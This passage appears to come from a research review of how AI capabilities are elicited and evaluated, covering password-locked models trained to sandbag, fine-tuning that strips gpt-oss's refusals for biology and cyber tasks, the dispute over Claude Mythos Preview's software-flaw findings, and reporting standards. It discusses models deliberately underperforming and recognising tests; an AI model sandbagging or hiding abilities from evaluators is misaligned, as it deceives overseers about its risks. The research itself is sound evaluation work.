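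Fine-tuning worked well when the demonstrations were good. For tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on some types of problem also unlocked performance on others, even those hidden behind a different password. Poor demonstrations left the models below their true level however many there were. This is a worry for models that surpass human experts, since nobody could write adequate demonstrations for them. Without good demonstrations, reinforcement learning could often recover most of the ability, provided that someone could recognise a good answer and the model sometimes produced one.

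*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared more methods and added a harder type of model, in which circuit-breaking strengthens the password lock. Circuit-breaking is training that scrambles the model's internal processing whenever the password is absent. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarise the results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for code generation. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations as the model runs, failed.

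Le and colleagues found that steering had failed largely because of how people did it. They take the difference between a model's average activations when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, which gives a direction v. Steering pushes the activations some distance along v. Their method instead sets the position along v to the value t* seen in honest answers:

h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

The lock has a threshold. In one model, accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the position about 60% of the way to its honest value, then rose sharply. The edit is the same for every question and contains no answers, so it is better evidence than fine-tuning that the ability was in the weights.

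They measured success as the share of the gap recovered, where 0% is the locked score and 100% is the score with the password:

| Models tested | Share of the gap recovered by the edit |
|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models, multiple-choice questions | 94–101% |
| Two Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game* | 94% and 99% |
| A Gemma 2 model from *The Elicitation Game* | 44% |
| Three password-locked coding models | 92–105% |
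| A password-locked general model, coding tasks | 39% |
| Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken model | −11% |

Fine-tuning recovered 90–103% on the eleven password-locked models. Adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%. On the circuit-broken model, fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%, even though the password still produced nearly full performance. An evaluator without the password could have wrongly concluded that the ability was gone.

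Results for the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game* can depend heavily on how an evaluator reads the answer. When Le and colleagues looked only at the letter the model chose, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap. But the model's free text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers. Another edit restored the activations almost exactly along the direction the lock depends on, but it recovered none of the ability because later layers scrambled the processing again. A probe can therefore find information that the model can't use.

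Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, intervened on a different part of the model, the attention heads, which carry information between tokens. They compared how the heads' activity varied together when four models answered honestly and when a prompt pushed them to answer wrongly. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections to their usual group recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random heads, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The same information also improved existing elicitation methods, including ones that change the weights, so those methods had left some of the ability unrecovered. The result of fine-tuning also depends on the data, the number of examples and many settings, so an evaluator learns rather little from one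 failed attempt.

Researchers deliberately made the models in all these experiments underperform, and how they did so may make the ability easier to recover. Le and colleagues' method needs a few samples of honest behaviour, which they obtained by using the password. With samples from school science questions, they recovered about 90% of the gap on a test of hazardous knowledge, but only about 28% when they obtained their honest reference without the password. A direction taken from a model that underperforms because of its prompt also did not help with one trained to underperform. Nobody knows whether a model that came to underperform by itself would resemble any of these cases.

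### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to inform a release decision. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before OpenAI published its weights. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch, and they simulated that attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

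They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version for biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser.

The biology version improved substantially on several tests. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the model tried more often and could look things up when it did. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite extra training on that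 skill, and taking a majority vote among several answers did not help.

OpenAI had also reduced some of the biology data in gpt-oss's original training by about half. To see whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction, and compared them. The two performed about equally well in biology.

Training added very little in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. 74% of the time, the fine-tuned agent didn't try to browse, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Without hints, every model scored zero on five cyber ranges. Training on successful examples and choosing the best of several proposed actions added at most four points.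 Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges.

Most of the failures on the cybersecurity tasks were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or abandoning a good approach too early. A better scaffold might fix some of these. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and acknowledge that dividing work among several agents has helped in other studies. Their result is therefore stronger evidence of what fine-tuning adds than of the most an attacker could achieve.

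Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned versions with models that people could already use. Overall, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold, although the two were about equal on a set of outside biology tests. On those tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing, a leading open-weight model at the time. On most of the biology tests, another open model already came close to gpt-oss as released. They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biology capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

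The other open models did not receive the same fine-tuning as gpt-oss. This probably makes gpt-oss look stronger by comparison and overstates its marginal risk, which is the safer direction for an error. It doesn't help determine whether gpt-oss could reach a fixed danger level, because the simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets may have led to an underestimate of what the model can do.

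For a developer deciding whether to publish weights, how much money and expertise fine-tuning takes matters more than whether it elicits an ability or teaches it. Outsiders have removed refusals from many open models, so the developer should assume this will happen soon after release. Wallace and colleagues think assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice has. A novice may therefore get only part of the improvement they measured, unless someone more skilled publishes a fine-tuned version.

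## A disputed case: the software flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could start securing important software before similar models became widely available. Within two days, the security company AISLE replied that small, cheap models could do much of the same work when given the relevant code, and that the system around the model mattered more than the model itself. Anthropic sells access to models and AISLE sells a system for finding and fixing flaws, so each company was arguing for the importance of its own product.

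### What Anthropic reported

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash machines over a network. Another, 17 years old, let an outsider take complete control of certain servers running FreeBSD, a related system. The researchers had also found thousands of other serious flaws, but more than 99% of the total were still unfixed, so outsiders could check very little of this.

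The scaffold was simple:

1. Software starts a container, cut off from the internet, that holds the target program and its source code.
2. Claude rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw.
3. Starting with the highest-rated files, the scaffold runs many copies of Mythos Preview in Claude Code, each focused on a different file. The prompt is a paragraph that essentially asks for a security flaw. The agent can read the code, run the program and test its suspicions.
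4. Most of the flaws described involve memory errors, which a tool called AddressSanitizer detects when the program runs. A crash report from this tool is close to proof that the flaw is real.
5. Another Mythos Preview agent reviews each report and discards trivial ones.

About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Carlini and colleagues report costs but not token budgets. On FreeBSD, the model also wrote a working attack without human help after the initial request.

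Most of this scaffold is easy to copy. The model itself ranks the files, runs the experiments and reviews the reports, and AddressSanitizer is free. Mythos Preview therefore deserves credit for these findings on the bounded-help reading of "can", if an attacker could afford a thousand runs.

Whether an older model would have found the same flaws is a separate question. Anthropic's comparisons provide better evidence about building attacks than about finding flaws. When Carlini and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when they reran the experiment. In another test, models tried to crash about 1,000 open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Opus 4.6 reached the third of five severity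 levels only once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program's execution, on ten targets.

### Eight models and one function

Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, replied for the company in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He took the single function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, added an explanation of where its input came from, and asked eight small or cheap models to assess it. Each model had one call and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its weights for any one token. The OpenBSD flaw, which depends on a subtle arithmetic error, was much harder for the models. Fort's grades for those answers ranged from A+ to F, and the F went to a model that declared the code robust.

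A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw after the FreeBSD code had been repaired. On 9 April, Fort added a test of six models on both versions, with three runs each:

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
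| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

Only GPT-OSS-120b was reliable on both. A program that always printed "vulnerable" would have matched the last three models on the FreeBSD code. Those models showed more understanding than such a program by correctly describing how the original flaw worked, but they then invented reasons why the repaired code was unsafe.

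Fort says that the models received the relevant function, often with a hint, so their results are an upper bound on what they would achieve in an autonomous search. He also says that he did not test whether they could find the flaw in a whole codebase or build a working attack.

### AISLE's argument for the system

Fort's conclusion is that "the moat is the system, not the model", where a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. His argument has six premises:

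1. Finding and fixing flaws involves separate jobs: choosing which code to examine, spotting a flaw, checking that it is real and repairing it.
2. Cheap models can spot many flaws once they have the right code.
3. No model is best at every job.
4. A well-designed scaffold can supply the right code, as Anthropic's does by ranking files.
5. A scaffold can also filter out the false alarms that cheap models raise.
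6. Cheap models can examine everything, which makes up for their weaker reasoning.

The claim that no model is best at everything has good support. Qwen3 32B handled the FreeBSD code well but failed completely on the OpenBSD code. The comparison with Anthropic's scaffold is weaker than it looks, because in that scaffold Claude ranks the files and then has to find the flawed function within a file. The model therefore does much of the work that Fort assigns to the system.

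The conclusion could also mean either that improving the scaffold raises performance more than improving the model does, or that good models are easy to buy, so a company gains its advantage from everything else. The second claim could be true even if the model accounted for nearly all of the performance, as long as every competitor could get an equally good one.

### Is isolating the function most of the task?

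FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files. Someone who already knows where the flaw is and gives the model only the function containing it has removed nearly all the searching. But a scaffold with no information about the flaw could give the model every function in turn, and the model would eventually see the same code. The search would then require only computing power, and the difficulty would shift to telling real flaws from false alarms.

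Suppose a codebase has 100,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise about 5,000 false alarms, or 500 for every real flaw. The tests on repaired code are therefore a better guide to how a model would perform in a full search than the eight successes out of eight.

AISLE answered this objection about a week after Anthropic's announcement. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that examines each file separately. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, uses it to look for flaws, and then reviews each reported flaw sceptically over several rounds, searching the rest of the code for text that might refute it. The scanner never runs the program.

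Fort tried six models on the complete 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired file, they correctly raised no alarm about it in 17 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20b, which had failed all three times on the repaired function, passed all three times on the repaired file with the same weights. This is good evidence that a scaffold can correct a model's false alarms, although these figures don't count alarms about other parts of the file.

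Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of alarms remained after the automatic review. He examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. All the experiments together cost less than $100.

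This is real discovery by a cheap model in a full codebase. AISLE's prompts contain expert knowledge about common memory errors, but that knowledge applies to any program of this type, so it counts as general help under METR's 2024 guidelines. The coding assistants make it harder to credit the cheap model, since they may have run on much stronger models. Fort also replayed only the easier of the two famous flaws, and expects the scanner to miss many of the flaws that AISLE's full system found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

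An independent rerun shows how much work the false alarms create. In the blog post *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, who teaches courses on such tools, ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both missed the known flaw at first, but Gemma 4 31B caught it in all 17 repeat scans, and GPT-OSS-20b's review kept it in 11 of 14 repeats. Gemma's original run ended with 30 findings marked valid, but only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the known flaw. Adding a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 findings to five. The author designed this stage after reading those findings, so it may work less well elsewhere. The whole project used about 10.8 million tokens.

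Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published on 17 April by another company that sells security tools, directly tested how much isolating the flawed function helps. It ran five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times on each flaw with a plain prompt and no hints. Given the whole OpenBSD file, models named the flawed function as their main finding in only 1 of 40 runs. Given the function alone, most models explained two of the flaw's three parts, but only 4 of 40 runs identified the arithmetic error, which Fort's prompt had told models to consider.

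Isolating a function is therefore scaffolding if software can do it for every function without knowing where the flaw is. A hint about the particular error does not count as scaffolding, because nobody could write it before finding the flaw. AISLE has shown that cheap models can find the FreeBSD flaw without such a hint, but has not shown the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

### AISLE's later findings

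Fort's later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, reports that AISLE found three more FreeBSD vulnerabilities after developers had fixed the ones Anthropic publicised. By his count, public advisories from that period credit each company with three. In OpenSSL's April 2026 release, they credit AISLE with five and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had also reported. He limits his claim to finding flaws and does not say that AISLE matches Mythos at writing attacks.

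The projects' maintainers confirmed these vulnerabilities. But the counts don't show how much each company spent or how thoroughly it searched, and most of Anthropic's findings were still secret in April. AISLE may have found flaws that Mythos Preview missed, or flaws in code that Mythos Preview was never asked to examine. Fort also says that AISLE's system can use models fine-tuned by security professionals, so some of the credit may belong to a better model rather than a better scaffold.

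### Tests with the same scaffold

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* compares GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in opencode, a free coding agent. Vidoc, which sells a security product, gave each model the file containing a known flaw. The model divided the file into chunks itself, and a separate agent examined each chunk with access to the rest of the code.

Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a certificate-checking flaw in the Botan encryption library in all three runs. Neither fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg, which processes video, or wolfSSL, another encryption library. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw. Scanning a file cost less than $30. Vidoc does not report a token budget and did not attempt the attacks.

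Vidoc and Semgrep happened to use the same two models on the same two files, so their results make a rough two-by-two comparison:

| Flaw and model | Whole file, plain prompt (Semgrep) | File divided into chunks (Vidoc) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

On OpenBSD, the chunked workflow helped Opus 4.6 a great deal and GPT-5.4 not at all, so success seems to have needed both the right model and the right scaffold. The comparison exaggerates the scaffold's effect, because Semgrep counted a run as a success only if the flaw was its main finding. When given the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after reporting something else. In Vidoc's workflow, each chunk had its own agent, so the flaw competed with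 fewer other findings.

AISI tested Mythos Preview on attacks rather than on searching source code. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate network, it completed an average of 22 steps with a limit of 100 million tokens and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 with the same limit. Mythos Preview did not complete the industrial range, "Cooling Tower", until AISI tested a newer version of its weights.

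AISI later ran two leading open-weight models on the corporate network with the same token limit. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. So the choice of model matters in an ordinary scaffold. But AISI did not tune its setup to the open models, and AISLE thinks such tuning can make up for a weaker model.

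An attacker could also run a cheaper model many more times. AISI estimated that a full run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.6, so about 70 DeepSeek runs would cost as much as one Opus run. The extra attempts help only if the cheaper model sometimes gets past the difficult steps.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence up to June. It combines about fifteen tests, mostly of attack-writing, and estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI is less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that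 much spending. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would extend the two-by-two method to more models and scaffolds:

- **Models:** Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and a small open-weight model, each run in every scaffold.
- **Scaffolds:** a minimal loop, Anthropic's scaffold and AISLE's full system, with no model-specific training.
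- **Targets:** whole codebases with flaws that a neutral party knows about but has not published, along with repaired copies. The agents get no hints.
- **Budgets:** equal tokens in one version and equal money in another, because AISLE's argument depends on cheap models being able to look more often.
- **Scores:** real flaws found, false alarms and hours of human checking, with attack-writing scored separately.

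If AISLE is right about performance, moving the small model from Anthropic's scaffold to AISLE's should improve results more than replacing the small model with Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview finds far more flaws in every scaffold, the model deserves most of the credit. It might instead lead only in the simpler scaffolds, which would suggest that AISLE's software can partly compensate for a weaker model.

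Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The nearest is by Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, who tested four other models under eight conditions in October, on a real codebase whose flaws were not public. These are the average numbers of confirmed security flaws per run under three of those conditions:

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map of the code |
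|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The results give each side some support. With the detailed prompt, Composer-2.5 found slightly more flaws than GPT-5.5 at less than a fifth of the cost per run, as AISLE would expect. But Gemma's best result across the eight conditions was less than a third of GPT-5.5's worst, so none of these scaffolds made up for a very weak model. GLM-5.1 more than doubled its score with the detailed prompt, but its cost per run rose from $13 to $71, so some of the gain may have come from the model doing more work.

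Galea Curmi and Wilde separately compared 24 combinations of model and scaffold and confirmed 265 security flaws. The best combination found 60% of them over two runs, which supports Fort's view that no single model is enough. But they ran each combination only twice and did not use the same base scaffold for every model, so the differences between models are not purely due to the weights.

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests one part of the job, constructing an input that makes a program reach a chosen piece of code. With feedback on its progress and up to 24 hours per task, GLM-5.2 succeeded on 41.7% of tasks in Claude Code but 10.0% in Terminus 2, another general scaffold. The five models tested in both scaffolds scored between 23.3% and 41.7% in Claude Code, so the gap between GLM-5.2's two scores was larger than the gap between the best and worst models in Claude Code. The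 paper reports no token budget and does not include Mythos Preview.

Restricted access is one reason the decisive test is missing. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) explains that in August the company could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security harness. Mythos found 20 of 144 known flaws (14%) of one type, which let users open other people's records, while Claude Opus 5 found 38% with a standard prompt. Semgrep could not tell whether the model or the harness caused the low score. Another model in the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 6.5 times as many flaws with its best harness, Semgrep's own product, as with its worst.

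## What laboratories and government institutes report

Semgrep could not explain Mythos's low score, even though it knew which harness Anthropic had required. Readers of a published evaluation often know less. They usually can't repeat the test either, because the tasks may be secret or the model no longer available, so they depend on what the evaluator wrote down.

### Nine details a reader needs

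To divide the credit for a score, a reader needs to know:

- the exact model version, because developers use one name for versions that refuse different requests
- the scaffold, because it may do part of the task itself
- the tools, including any internet access, because a model that lacks a necessary command will fail whatever its ability
- the token budget, because a score that was still rising when the tokens ran out is only a lower bound
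- the number of attempts and the rule for combining them, because one success in thirty and thirty in thirty can both count as "solved"
- the verifier, because an attacker may have no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one
- any fine-tuning, with the amount of data, because the training may have taught the ability
- the tuning effort in working hours, because two months of specialist attention can make a weak model look better than a neglected strong one
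- at least one ablation, ideally the same scaffold with an older model, because a single score can't be divided.

One person can supply most of this information, as Starace's comparison of three scaffolds on GAIA shows. Starace used dated identifiers for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose plain names can later point to different weights. Google offered no such identifier for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Starace warns that this may prevent others from reproducing the result. The software retried attempts that crashed but never those that produced a wrong answer. It completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned attempts, and Starace lists which 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level were incomplete.

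Starace had also planned to turn reasoning on and to give every scaffold the same tools, but did neither. The paper discloses both changes, so readers can see why the 28-point gap between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 needs caution.

### Several versions under one name

AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range shows why it matters which version of a model is tested. Thesis9 reports that AISI tested the model before its release, with the cyber safeguards off. OpenAI then released it with tighter safeguards on high-risk security work, and offers a more permissive version to approved users through its Daybreak programme. The name therefore covers at least three versions, and AISI recorded its 12 successes in 12 runs on the one with the safeguards off. That result is the right one for estimating what someone who stole the weights could do, but it overstates what an ordinary customer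 could do, as AISI points out.

Anthropic sometimes tests both the fully trained model and a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. On a test of running a political influence campaign, Anthropic found that the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused the tasks, while the helpful-only version performed well below the level needed to run an operation by itself. The refusals alone would not have shown what the model could do, because in Harding and Sharadin's terms it wasn't trying. The helpful-only result is evidence of the fully trained model's ability, provided the two versions differ in little except their willingness to help.

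Published weights make it easier to identify which version of a model was tested. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated three DeepSeek models by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. Anyone can obtain the same files and repeat the tests. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, outsiders have to trust that the developer hasn't changed it.

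### How to read a count of successes

In its early 2025 reports, OpenAI counted a hacking task as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 attempts, while Anthropic allowed 30. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts at every task would, on average, solve 46% of the tasks under OpenAI's rule and 79% under Anthropic's. A reader comparing the two companies' figures could have mistaken a difference in counting for a large difference in ability.

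A single set of results can still follow different rules. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model that OpenAI released in September 2026, reports that the average success rate on one group of tests, CyScenarioBench, rose from 27% to 59%. For another group, the Atomic suite, it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. Suppose for illustration that each challenge got ten attempts. The model could then have succeeded in as few as 20 of the 220 attempts or as many as 200, so its average success rate could be anywhere from 9% to 91%.

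Irregular's third group of challenges, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of these challenges, so a change in the tasks cannot explain the improvement. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. If a model fails a challenge a hundred times, that is much better evidence that it cannot solve the challenge than a single failure would be.

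Reporting the best run can mislead in the same way as counting any success. The five hours in the title of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is the time of the fastest run. That run cost about $50, but Thesis9 gives the model's median cost per success as about $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two models that solved the range, the median was $429.

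Costs help a reader judge what an attacker could afford, but they are a poor substitute for token budgets. They change whenever a developer changes its prices, and the same money buys far more tokens from a cheap model than from an expensive one. They also combine input and output tokens, which developers usually price differently.

### What recent reports contain

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a general section on elicitation and separate ones for cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The manipulation section is less than a page long, while the assessment of whether the model has reached Google's capability thresholds in that area is about eleven. Length is only a rough guide, since half a page could hold all nine details. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also has a section on whether the model recognised tests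 and deliberately underperformed, which readers need to know before treating a low score as evidence of inability.

The biology and cybersecurity sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separate the tests that OpenAI used to judge its thresholds from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which scores contributed to the decision and where the missing details would matter most. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol were Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement.

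In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that results on some of the biology tests fell slightly and worries that the models may have underperformed on purpose. OpenAI did find more signs that Astra recognised tests than it had with GPT-6 Astra. But chance, or a change in training or prompting, could also explain a slight fall. To choose between these explanations, a reader would need the number of attempts and a comparison of the two models in an identical setup.

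Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the card's cyber evaluations, including tests of writing attacks on Firefox. If both models had the same scaffold and budget, and similar tuning, the improvement comes from the newer model's weights.

Starace reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the rest. Any benefit from the extra work would raise those two models' horizons relative to the others. METR treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds, but the trend's slope can still be distorted if some bounds are closer to the true value than others.

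The table sets out what these and some earlier evaluations offer a reader who wants to assign credit:

| Evaluation | Details that help | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, December 2026 | 12 runs each, one of which an infrastructure fault cut short; safeguards off; no internet access | A setup error gave the models extra access at the start |
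| AISI, Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", April 2026 | 10 attempts, up to 100 million tokens each; Claude Opus 4.6 had the same limit | The range had a planted route and no defenders |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, February 2026 | Two named scaffolds per model; 8 million tokens per task for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5 | Each commercial scaffold ran only one of the models |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, April 2026 | About 1,000 runs for less than $20,000; simple scaffold, described step by step | Costs but no token budget |
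| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 on influence campaigns, 2026 | Results with and without training to refuse | The two versions may differ in other ways |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Separate sections for the tests used to judge thresholds | The model shows more signs of recognising tests |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Elicitation sections for cybersecurity and manipulation | A low score may reflect underperformance, a possibility that Google examines for weapons-related tests |
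| CAISI, three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Published weights on CAISI's own servers | The models are more than a year old |

### What Zero Energy adds

The Zero Energy result is unusually informative about how much credit the model deserves. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that experts had reviewed the network's security and nobody had planted a route into it. Agents therefore lacked the help they had on earlier ranges, where they could reasonably expect that there was something to find.

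According to Thesis9, AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. A tool the model writes during the run is credited to the model, whereas one that specialists wrote in advance would count as part of the scaffold. The evaluator still supplied the computer the model's tool runs on.

Replacing either Astra model with GPT-5.6 Sol turned success into failure, as the difference-making reading requires. But AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The comparison therefore supports crediting the Astra models with a large advantage under these conditions, but doesn't show that Sol lacks the ability.

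The setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them login details. Without a run that starts outside the network, nobody can tell how much this access helped. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which would serve as an ablation of the extra access.

A test by the US consultancy Booz Allen shows how much a second scaffold can change a published comparison. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos completed an attack on a live network at first, but a cheap harness then closed the gap with the other models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) warns that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk" and treats the model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy as a single unit to measure.

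That is the right unit for a defender. Completing the attack is the highest possible result, so the test can't rank the agents that do it or show that their models are equally capable. A harder network might separate them again. Booz Allen later tested newer models and put the results in an addendum, leaving the original findings unchanged, so readers can compare the two sets of rankings.

### AISI's elicitation protocol

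Complete disclosure is of limited use if the experiment was poor. In 2025, AISI spent two months standardising how its own teams run elicitation experiments and published a checklist of good practice. For example, a researcher who suspects that an agent fails on long tasks because it forgets passwords might use this method to test whether a notes file would help.

1. The researcher sets a baseline, which here means the same agent on the same tasks without the file.
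2. They decide what kind of analysis to do. If the file should help mainly on long tasks, they choose that comparison in advance, so they can't search the results afterwards for a group of tasks where it happened to work.
3. They run a small pilot study. This may reveal that the agent never opens the file, or that scores vary so much between runs that the main experiment needs more attempts.
4. They improve the scaffold on development tasks and measure the final version on separate test tasks.
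5. They record the result in a standard format, whether or not the file helped.

AISI asks its researchers to watch for two ways the separation in step 4 can fail. One is data leakage, where information about the test tasks gets into the development work. If the researcher reads the test transcripts and adds a hint about where passwords tend to be, the score no longer measures how well the scaffold works on a new network. The other is a shift between the development and test tasks. A notes file developed on ten-step exercises may be useless on a 200-step range, so a disappointing test score may mean that the researcher developed the scaffold on the wrong tasks.

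Li's results on office work and Riegler's on planted flaws would both have been stronger with this separation. Both teams disclosed the limits of their results, but readers can't tell from those disclosures how well the same scaffolds would have done on fresh tasks.

AISI asks researchers to share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Sharing them also helps readers avoid mistaking luck for improvement. Suppose a team tries 20 useless changes to a scaffold, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to help by luck. The chance that at least one seems to help is 64%. If the team reports only that one, readers will wrongly conclude that it improved the scaffold. AISI describes this sharing as an internal practice, though, so outside readers won't necessarily see the negative results.

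The checklist also covers elicitation. Before concluding that a model can't do something, researchers should find and fix gross failures, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms and has a working group to develop them. Two competent teams could follow the checklist and still build scaffolds of different quality, so readers also need to know how much effort each team spent.

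### Standards for published reports

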